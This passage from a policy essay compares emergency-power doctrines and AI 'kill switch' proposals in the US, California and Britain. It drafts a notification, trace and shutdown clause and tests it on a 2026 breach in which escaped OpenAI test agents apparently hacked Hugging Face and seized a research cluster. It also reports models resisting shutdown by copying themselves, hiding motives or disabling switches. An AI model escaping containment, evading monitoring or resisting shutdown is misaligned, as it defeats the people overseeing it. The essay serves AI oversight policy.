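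The Parliament's clause separates those who declare the emergency from the body that acts, and it makes the powers easy to end. But it does not define an emergency or specify how far the measures may affect fundamental rights. Cinnirella objects that it would cover floods, financial panics and armed attacks alike, and that judges would have few limits to enforce. She would rather widen Article 122(2), after a calm debate about what it should cover, and add a separate clause for epidemics. Like the Parliament, Arribas (2025), in *Regulating European Emergency Powers*, wants a state of emergency in the treaties, but with rules on when it can be declared, who holds which powers, how those powers are checked and how rights may be restricted.

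### White's normal regime for extreme times

White shares much of Kreuder-Sonnen's diagnosis but thinks an emergency constitution might make matters worse. He asks why leaders who are likely to abuse emergency powers would accept rules that restrain them, or obey those rules later. If the Parliament voted to end an emergency against the Council's wishes, the Council could ignore the vote, put pressure on members, or let the emergency lapse and seek a new one. Similarly, in July 1930 the German Reichstag cancelled an emergency decree, as the constitution allowed, and President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version.

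White also expects harm from rules that leaders obey. He cites *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge's 2004 reply to Ackerman, for the point that politicians who oppose a state of emergency are easy to portray as soft. EU institutions compete for power, so they might vote on a state of emergency according to which of them would gain from it. Leaders with extra powers in reserve also have less reason to deal with problems early. In *Constitutionalising the EU in an age of emergencies*, White calls emergency politics "always in some sense the legacy of policy failure". Roman dictators served for at most six months, which suited wars fought in a campaigning season, but the causes of debt crises and climate disasters have no such natural end.

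White's alternative is a government with the same powers in good times and bad. Commissioners could be members of the Parliament, which would control policy. The Council would become a second chamber that scrutinises decisions, the European Council would disappear, and the Eurogroup would lose any official role. He considers consent more important than speed, partly because people are more likely to comply with measures they have had a say in. He points to Finland, Belgium and Taiwan, where parliaments were closely involved in handling the pandemic.

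Abolishing the European Council, as White proposes, would require a far larger treaty change than an emergency constitution. White concedes that citizens would probably have to impose the change on the present authorities, but replies that every EU reform is difficult, so the ambitious one should not be ruled out. That is not very convincing, because governments would surely find it harder to abolish the European Council than to add a chapter on emergencies. His doubts about whether leaders would accept restraints apply more strongly to his own proposal than to an emergency constitution.

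An AI agent that can spread through hospitals in an afternoon also weakens the case for putting consent before speed. A parliament can still consent in advance by passing a law that says who may give which orders. But Kreuder-Sonnen's sequence would need to change, because the agent could do its damage before ministers had voted to declare an emergency. An official would have to act first, and a different body would have to confirm or cancel the order within days. Ackerman's proposed rules for the first week of an emergency and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act both work this way.

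White's idea of permanent powers may still suit many AI incidents. Authorities recall contaminated food and faulty cars without declaring an emergency. If people accept that a regulator can stop a single dangerous AI product at any time, with a prompt hearing afterwards, that power can be part of ordinary law. An emergency declaration would then be needed only for broader orders, such as disconnecting whole data centres.

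### Gross: break the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to act outside the law, and that they should then admit it publicly and let parliament and the public approve or punish them. Not knowing whether they will be forgiven makes officials think harder before acting, and the law stays intact because nobody has stretched it to cover what they did. In *Misguided Response*, Gross also questions whether counterterrorism measures can be kept separate from ordinary law. People tolerate harsh measures more easily if they believe the two are separate, which is a problem for any emergency constitution that depends on that separation.

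Ackerman replies that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up fear to keep doing it. White adds that judgement comes late, after leaders have changed the facts. For example, the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans in 1944, and Congress compensated the survivors only in 1988.

Kreuder-Sonnen still recommends the candour Gross proposed while the EU has no emergency constitution. Leaders would say openly that a measure may exceed their mandate, and parliaments and the public would judge it. This would have been better than the EU's usual practice of stretching a treaty article to fit, but it might have made some useful measures easier to defeat in court.

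Gross's approach seems particularly ill-suited to an AI shutdown. It works best when officials can carry out the forbidden act themselves, but most AI systems run on private companies' machines. If a cloud company obeys an openly unlawful order, every customer it disconnects could sue, so its lawyers would probably advise it to wait. Later approval also does little good if the harm cannot be undone, whether patients die because of a mistaken shutdown or an agent does the damage because nobody stopped it.

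### Do prepared powers invite use?

Ackerman himself sums up this objection as "if you build it, they will come". The use of Article 122 supports the objection, since the Council adopted more regulations under that article in 2022 and 2023 than in the previous twelve years. Yet governments have hardly used the solidarity and migration clauses, and the Temporary Protection Directive went unused for two decades.

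One likely reason for the difference is that Article 122 is vaguely worded and lets the Council act without the Parliament. Another may be that it covers money and markets, where governments want to intervene more often than disasters occur. Either way, the record suggests that the use of a power depends much more on its wording and on how many bodies must agree than on its mere existence.

### Can a trigger foresee the event?

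A narrow trigger for emergency powers may miss the next crisis, just as Article 122(2) fitted Greece poorly in 2010, but a broad one gives leaders more room for abuse. Defining the harm and leaving the cause open, as Britain's law does, partly solves this. Kreuder-Sonnen relies more on procedure than on definitions, so that anyone declaring an emergency on doubtful grounds must at least persuade a second institution.

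In the forum by Heupel and colleagues, the political theorist Markus Patberg argues that EU leaders tend to create new institutions in a crisis, and that no constitution can authorise unknown institutions in advance without giving leaders open-ended power. Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that a well-designed emergency constitution would have to limit the creation of such permanent institutions. In the euro crisis, these rules might have allowed the three-year rescue fund but required an EU treaty change for its permanent successor.

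Patberg also doubts that judges would enforce the limits during a crisis. Jens Elo Rytter, a law professor writing in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2025), thinks courts should defer to governments mostly on whether a threat exists, and less on whether the response is proportionate, discriminatory or procedurally fair. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, did roughly this in a case about Denmark. It accepted that the large number of Syrian refugees in 2015 could justify a temporary halt to family reunification, but not a three-year one. But the ruling came in 2021, so it did little to help families during the crisis.

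### What if the wrong people hold the power?

In 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties under the same emergency article of the German constitution that Hindenburg had used in 1930. An authoritarian government can act without a written emergency power, but having one makes its orders look lawful, so civil servants and companies are more likely to obey. Letting one body declare an emergency and another act on it offers little protection once a single party controls both. A party would find it harder to gain that control in the EU than in one country, because no party governs all the member states.

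This objection is more serious for AI than for masks or gas. People use general-purpose AI to write, search for information and do their jobs, so a government that can switch off a popular model can also hinder journalists and opponents. It might switch one off a week before an election, on the grounds that the model was spreading dangerous falsehoods. Kreuder-Sonnen's protected rights would help, since the Charter includes freedom of expression, but a court might not rule until after the vote. Rising majorities would not help if the government had achieved its political aim within the first week.

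Without written powers, however, EU leaders improvised in earlier crises, and people affected by the Troika's conditions or the EU-Turkey Statement had great difficulty getting a court to examine those measures. Written powers can be abused, but they at least give opponents a rule to cite and a date on which to demand a vote.

Some of this is possible without changing the treaties. Kreuder-Sonnen urges parliaments to approve significant emergency measures only if they contain a sunset clause, and to insist on the right to withdraw any powers they grant. An ordinary EU law could include both safeguards and also separate declaring an emergency from acting on it. But it could not stop the Council from using Article 122 instead, and neither safeguard would apply there unless the Council chose to include it.

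## Which emergency powers should be prepared for AI?

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain are already considering ordinary laws of this kind. The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out California's plans, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) sets out those of a group of British MPs. Journalists call most of these plans "kill switches", a term that can mean a company's technical ability to stop its own model, an official's power to order the company to do so, or a national block on a model that runs abroad.

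| Proposal | Who could act | What they could do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a company to restrict or shut down a model | Bill before the House since 23 July |
| California's recommendations | State government | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Published 18 November; legislators would have to act |
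| British peers' amendment | British government | Shut down dangerous AI systems | The government opposes it |
| British government's amendment | British government | Investigate cyber incidents that involve AI | Tabled 19 October; detailed rules to follow |
| *Guardrails for growth* | British government | Restrict or halt a model's deployment | Published 18 November |

### The American bill

The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act on Ted Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before even OpenAI knew that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. This may explain why the bill deals so awkwardly with that kind of incident. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two events.

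The bill would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. Within 90 days of the bill's passage, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop such a system, shut it down completely or cut off individual users. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

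An incident counts if an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, or if it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also counts if the system hides a capability or action from monitoring, or escapes control by pursuing a goal neither its developer nor its operator intended.

This trigger is too strict in one way and too loose in another. The secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so an official who expects an agent to kill people within hours could not yet rely on the rule about deaths. But the rule about hiding actions from monitoring requires no harm, so a model that concealed a trivial shortcut could trigger it. Only the requirement that the order be proportionate would then protect the model's developer.

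The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. Since the Hugging Face breach grew out of hacking tests, OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies. The department could reply that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so judges would have to decide, probably long after the emergency.

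The revenue limit leaves another gap. In the example by Colgan and colleagues, a medium-sized firm runs the dangerous agent, and the large developer that licensed the model has no control over the agent. The department could therefore give orders only to the developer, which could not carry them out.

The next table compares the bill's procedure with two laws already in force.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU interim measures | Britain's Civil Contingencies Act |
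|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act | Threat of serious damage, urgent need and inadequate ordinary law |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting two other officials | Commission | Ministers |
| Possible orders | From suspending one account to a full shutdown | Measures such as keeping a model off the EU market | Almost anything within Britain |
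| Speed | No prior hearing | No prior hearing | Within hours |
| Review | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | EU courts | Parliament and the courts |
| Expiry of an order | None | No maximum | 30 days at most |
| Companies' duties beforehand | Maintain a shutdown mechanism; report incidents within 15 days | Report incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | None specific to AI |

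A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but that time limit would not apply to the court's decision. Its customers would be warned where practicable but could not use this procedure themselves. An order could therefore stay in force indefinitely unless the secretary or a court ended it.

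After a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. The department would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

Critics raised two practical problems. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model may resist shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught models trying all three. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that businesses would lose a service they depend on. The bill deals better with the second problem, because it would require the department to consider, before writing its rules, whether to make companies move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

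Congress also has narrower options. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the breach. That bill would give officials information but no power to stop anything, which might make it easier to pass.

### California's plan

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations of 18 November call for the state to set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing from training to deployment, and expand incident reporting. Companies would also have to prepare "verified" protocols for shutting down their models,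 which the state could order them to use immediately in an emergency.

California wants the shutdown "verified", meaning that someone confirms beforehand that it would work. Under the federal bill, the department would inspect a company after an order to check that it had complied. Newsom also ordered agencies to implement two recent laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors faster, so the state may soon have people who can do the verification.

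California is better placed than most governments to enforce such an order because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. But legislators would have to define an emergency and decide how long an order may last. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so this work will fall to another governor.

The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap is risk regulation, because officials could set it months in advance. Combining it with a shutdown power may make the package harder to pass.

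### Why Britain rejected a kill switch

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down AI systems that threaten national security, arguing that Britain needs a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI within about a week. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use it or build another. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the decision. The magazine adds that a single country's switch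 would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

The government is right that blocking a model in Britain would not stop attackers abroad from using it against British targets such as hospitals.

The argument is much weaker when the agent runs in a British data centre or a British hospital has connected the agent to its records. A British order could stop the agent in either place, even if the same model kept running in California. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that announced a containment failure in 2026, and an order would certainly apply to its computers. Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act, the country's broadest emergency law, but a narrower power would let them act without invoking it.

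Others thought the peers had asked for too little. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms must also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. A hospital with no alternative to an American model will suffer in a shutdown whether the British or the American government orders it.

In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

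On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. The amendment addresses a real weakness, since Britain's institute has had to rely on companies' goodwill. But Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Seeking powers over the companies that make foreign models is also in some tension with the government's position in September, when it doubted that a British power could do much about those models.

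The business committee's report of 18 November lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. The AI Security Institute can find a model dangerous, but a developer whose own assessment differs does not have to act. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. It lists the release of model weights as a separate gap because a release cannot be reversed. A power to stop a model would therefore have to apply before its weights are released.

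The word "rejected" overstates how much the committee and the government disagree. The committee also notes that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and it concludes that Britain needs both domestic powers and an international agreement. It has asked for evidence on how to secure a global convention during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Early reports and access to information

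Officials cannot use any emergency power until they know something has happened. Probably no law required OpenAI to report the warning signs its staff saw in May. A short report within 24 hours of discovering an escape would have given a regulator some warning.

This duty should apply even if nobody has suffered harm, and it should cover tests. Existing rules start too late. California's 24-hour deadline, for example, applies only to imminent threats, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An agent that has left its test environment but has not yet attacked anyone may seem to fall under the slower 15-day deadline.

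Officials may receive more reports than they can read. California's governor refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms, and the AI Office's unit for advanced models is small. Companies afraid of fines might also report minor oddities. A one-page form limited to escapes and unauthorised access would reduce the problem, but the reports would still be of little use to an authority without enough staff to follow them up.

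Notification also fails when the company has not noticed its own agent's attack, as in the Hugging Face breach. A victim should therefore be able to ask the authority to trace the attack. The authority would send technical details to the largest developers and cloud companies, which would have to search their records and answer within a day.

Companies would object that such a search intrudes on customers who have done nothing wrong, and that a government could use it to find out what journalists or competitors were doing. The authority should therefore receive only a yes or no and the relevant account, and a judge should check its requests afterwards. A quick search can also miss something, so officials should not treat a "no" as conclusive. If legislators would accept only one power, either to obtain information or to stop models, the power to obtain information would probably be more useful,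 because officials can't order a company to stop a model until they have identified the company.

### Short orders from a named official

The June export order cut off all users of two Anthropic models because the company had no way to apply it more narrowly. The American bill's graduated measures are a sensible response. An official could slow a model, remove one capability, suspend some accounts or stop the model altogether, but only if the company had already built the controls.

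Officials should choose the least disruptive measure that is likely to work, which may be an immediate shutdown if an AI agent is spreading. The law should not oblige them to try every milder step first, because a capable agent may use the time to copy itself elsewhere.

The controls are also dangerous. An attacker who gained access to a mechanism that can stop a widely used model within minutes could do as much harm as many of the agents it was meant to stop. This is a good reason to leave the mechanism with the company and give officials only the power to order its use.

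Someone also has to sign the order, even while it is unclear which authority is responsible. A law could name one official and a deputy who may issue the first order whatever the cause of the incident, and let the other authorities take over later. In the EU the official would probably be the head of the AI Office, but the Commission would have to delegate the decision to them.

Giving this power to one person is risky. Even a small group can overlook things in a hurry, as the Commission did over Northern Ireland, and a politically loyal official could use a shutdown order against a model that annoys the government. Requiring a board to confirm the order afterwards would partly address these risks. Italy's data-protection authority had this requirement when its president, acting alone, stopped ChatGPT. A technical official is probably a better choice than a cabinet minister to issue the first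 order, because a minister has more to gain from looking decisive.

### Review, expiry and compensation

A court should examine an emergency order within days, not years later, as happened with the EU's energy levy. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would start by asking the official who gave the order to reconsider it, which is not enough. Customers should also be able to challenge the order in court, since a hospital may have much more to lose from a shutdown than the developer does.

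After two or three days, the official's evidence will be incomplete and some of it secret, so the judge may have little to assess and may simply defer. Even so, having to write down their reasons in time for a hearing should discourage officials from issuing careless orders. The judge could also look mainly at whether a narrower measure would have worked, which is easier to assess than how dangerous the agent is.

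Expiry dates help keep emergency powers from becoming permanent. The usual worry is that an order will expire while the AI agent is still active, or that a developer will wait for it to lapse without fixing anything. Allowing renewal solves most of this, provided someone other than the official who issued the order has to approve it. For broad orders that last for months, requiring a larger legislative majority at each renewal, as Ackerman proposes, would give the opposition a say.

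The law itself should also lapse after some years unless the legislature renews it. Otherwise officials might get used to issuing new orders, even if each one ends on time.

The evidence for compensation is the weakest, because no AI case has tested it. But it may be useful, since a cloud company might delay disconnecting customers for fear that they will sue. A law could protect companies from such lawsuits if they obey an order in good faith, and compensate uninvolved customers if a court later finds the order unjustified.

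Taxpayers might then have to pay for failures that a rich developer caused. Officials who feared a large bill might also hesitate when they should act. The state should therefore be able to recover the money from a developer whose negligence made the order necessary, and payments should cover direct losses such as the cost of replacement staff, not lost profits.

### Rehearsal and contacts abroad

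Exercises cost little compared with the other measures and could reduce the time officials lose debating whether they face a crisis. A useful exercise would include the developer, a cloud company and a hospital that depends on the model, because someone who would suffer from a shutdown is likely to raise problems officials miss.

Rehearsals can give false confidence, because a company may practise shutting down an obedient model, while the warning in Semafor is about models that resist. Testing the shutdown on the most capable model would be more informative but could interrupt service for customers. Companies could begin with internal copies, as long as an independent verifier sees the result.

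The British government's argument against a kill switch is also the best argument for having contacts abroad. If the agent runs on servers in another country, a British official needs to know whom to call there, even at night, and what evidence that person will require. Each country could name a contact point with the authority to pass requests to its companies.

Governments will hesitate to share such information, with some justification. Leaks spoiled the secret repair of PHP and the attempt to keep details of the encryption weaknesses vague, and a hostile government might want to study the agent. According to Telecompaper, the British government wants to limit information sharing under its cyber bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This would protect secrets but could slow a request to Japan or Singapore. A basic request needs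 only the server addresses, a description of the harm and the action sought, so a government can send one even to a country it does not trust.

### A short clause, tested on the Hugging Face breach

A law containing this minimum could be quite short. The numbers below are based on existing practice. European cybersecurity law requires a warning within 24 hours, and American temporary restraining orders can last 14 days.

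1. **Notice.** A developer that has reason to suspect that an AI agent has left the environment meant to contain it must tell the authority within 24 hours, even if the agent was in testing and has harmed nobody.
2. **Trace.** If an organisation reports an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin, the authority may require large developers and cloud companies to search their records and answer within 24 hours.
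3. **Order.** If an agent is causing serious harm, or is likely to within days, and ordinary procedures would be too slow, a named official may order a company to restrict, disconnect or stop it. The official must choose the least disruptive measure likely to work. The order lasts 72 hours.
4. **Review.** A judge may extend the order by up to 14 days at a time after hearing the company and affected customers. After 60 days, any extension also needs the legislature's approval.
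5. **Costs.** A company that obeys in good faith is not liable for doing so. The state compensates uninvolved customers for direct losses if the order was unjustified, and may recover its costs from a negligent developer.
6. **Preparation.** Large developers must be able to carry out such orders and must rehearse them twice a year with the authority and its foreign contact points. The law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

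The test assumes that the law was already in force in May 2026 and that OpenAI and the authority both followed it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the clause would have required or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet against the rules | Notice to the authority within a day |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal incident after an outage | A second notice by 6 July, if OpenAI suspected an escape |
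| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing yet, because neither company knows |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion, tells the public | A trace request that day, with answers due on 17 July |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster; OpenAI begins stopping the tests | An order, possible from 17 July if the trace succeeds |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach | Notice by 21 July, if the trace had failed |

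The notice in May offered the best chance to prevent the breach, though at a guess that chance was only about one in four. An official would have had to read the report, recognise that it was serious and persuade OpenAI to fix its containment more thoroughly than it did in July, when an outage had already drawn its leaders' attention. The duty would at least have forced the team that saw the agent to tell someone more senior, which might have helped OpenAI understand the outage.

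The trace could have identified the agents about three days sooner. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took a day to connect its models to the breach, so it could probably have met a 24-hour deadline. But that alert pointed to activity inside OpenAI's systems, whereas a trace request would have relied on what Hugging Face had recorded. If the trace had worked, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they took over its research cluster.

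The shutdown order would have added least. OpenAI stopped the tests itself once it understood what was happening, so an order would mainly have let an official check that every agent had stopped. It would have been much more useful in the first week of July, when OpenAI restarted the tests and the agents got out again, but an official could hardly have shown then that serious harm was likely within days. A looser trigger would have allowed a pause, but it would also let officials halt a company's internal research on weak evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to require the company to explain in writing, before restarting the tests, how it had closed the gaps.

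The AI Kill Switch Act would have done less. Even if its exclusion for testing did not apply, OpenAI could have counted 15 days from 20 July and waited until 4 August to report, two weeks after telling the public.

The clause fits this case well because it was written with the facts already known. It would have worked less well for the takeover of the German-language wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring did not catch. No notice would have been due until the company learned of the takeover, probably in August. The authority would still have known weeks before the public.

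An order to isolate machines would work worst against an agent built on a downloaded model and running on hijacked machines, because the authority would first have to ask cloud companies one by one whether any of the agent's traffic passed through their servers. The order could then isolate the machines those companies controlled, but somebody would still have to find the rest.
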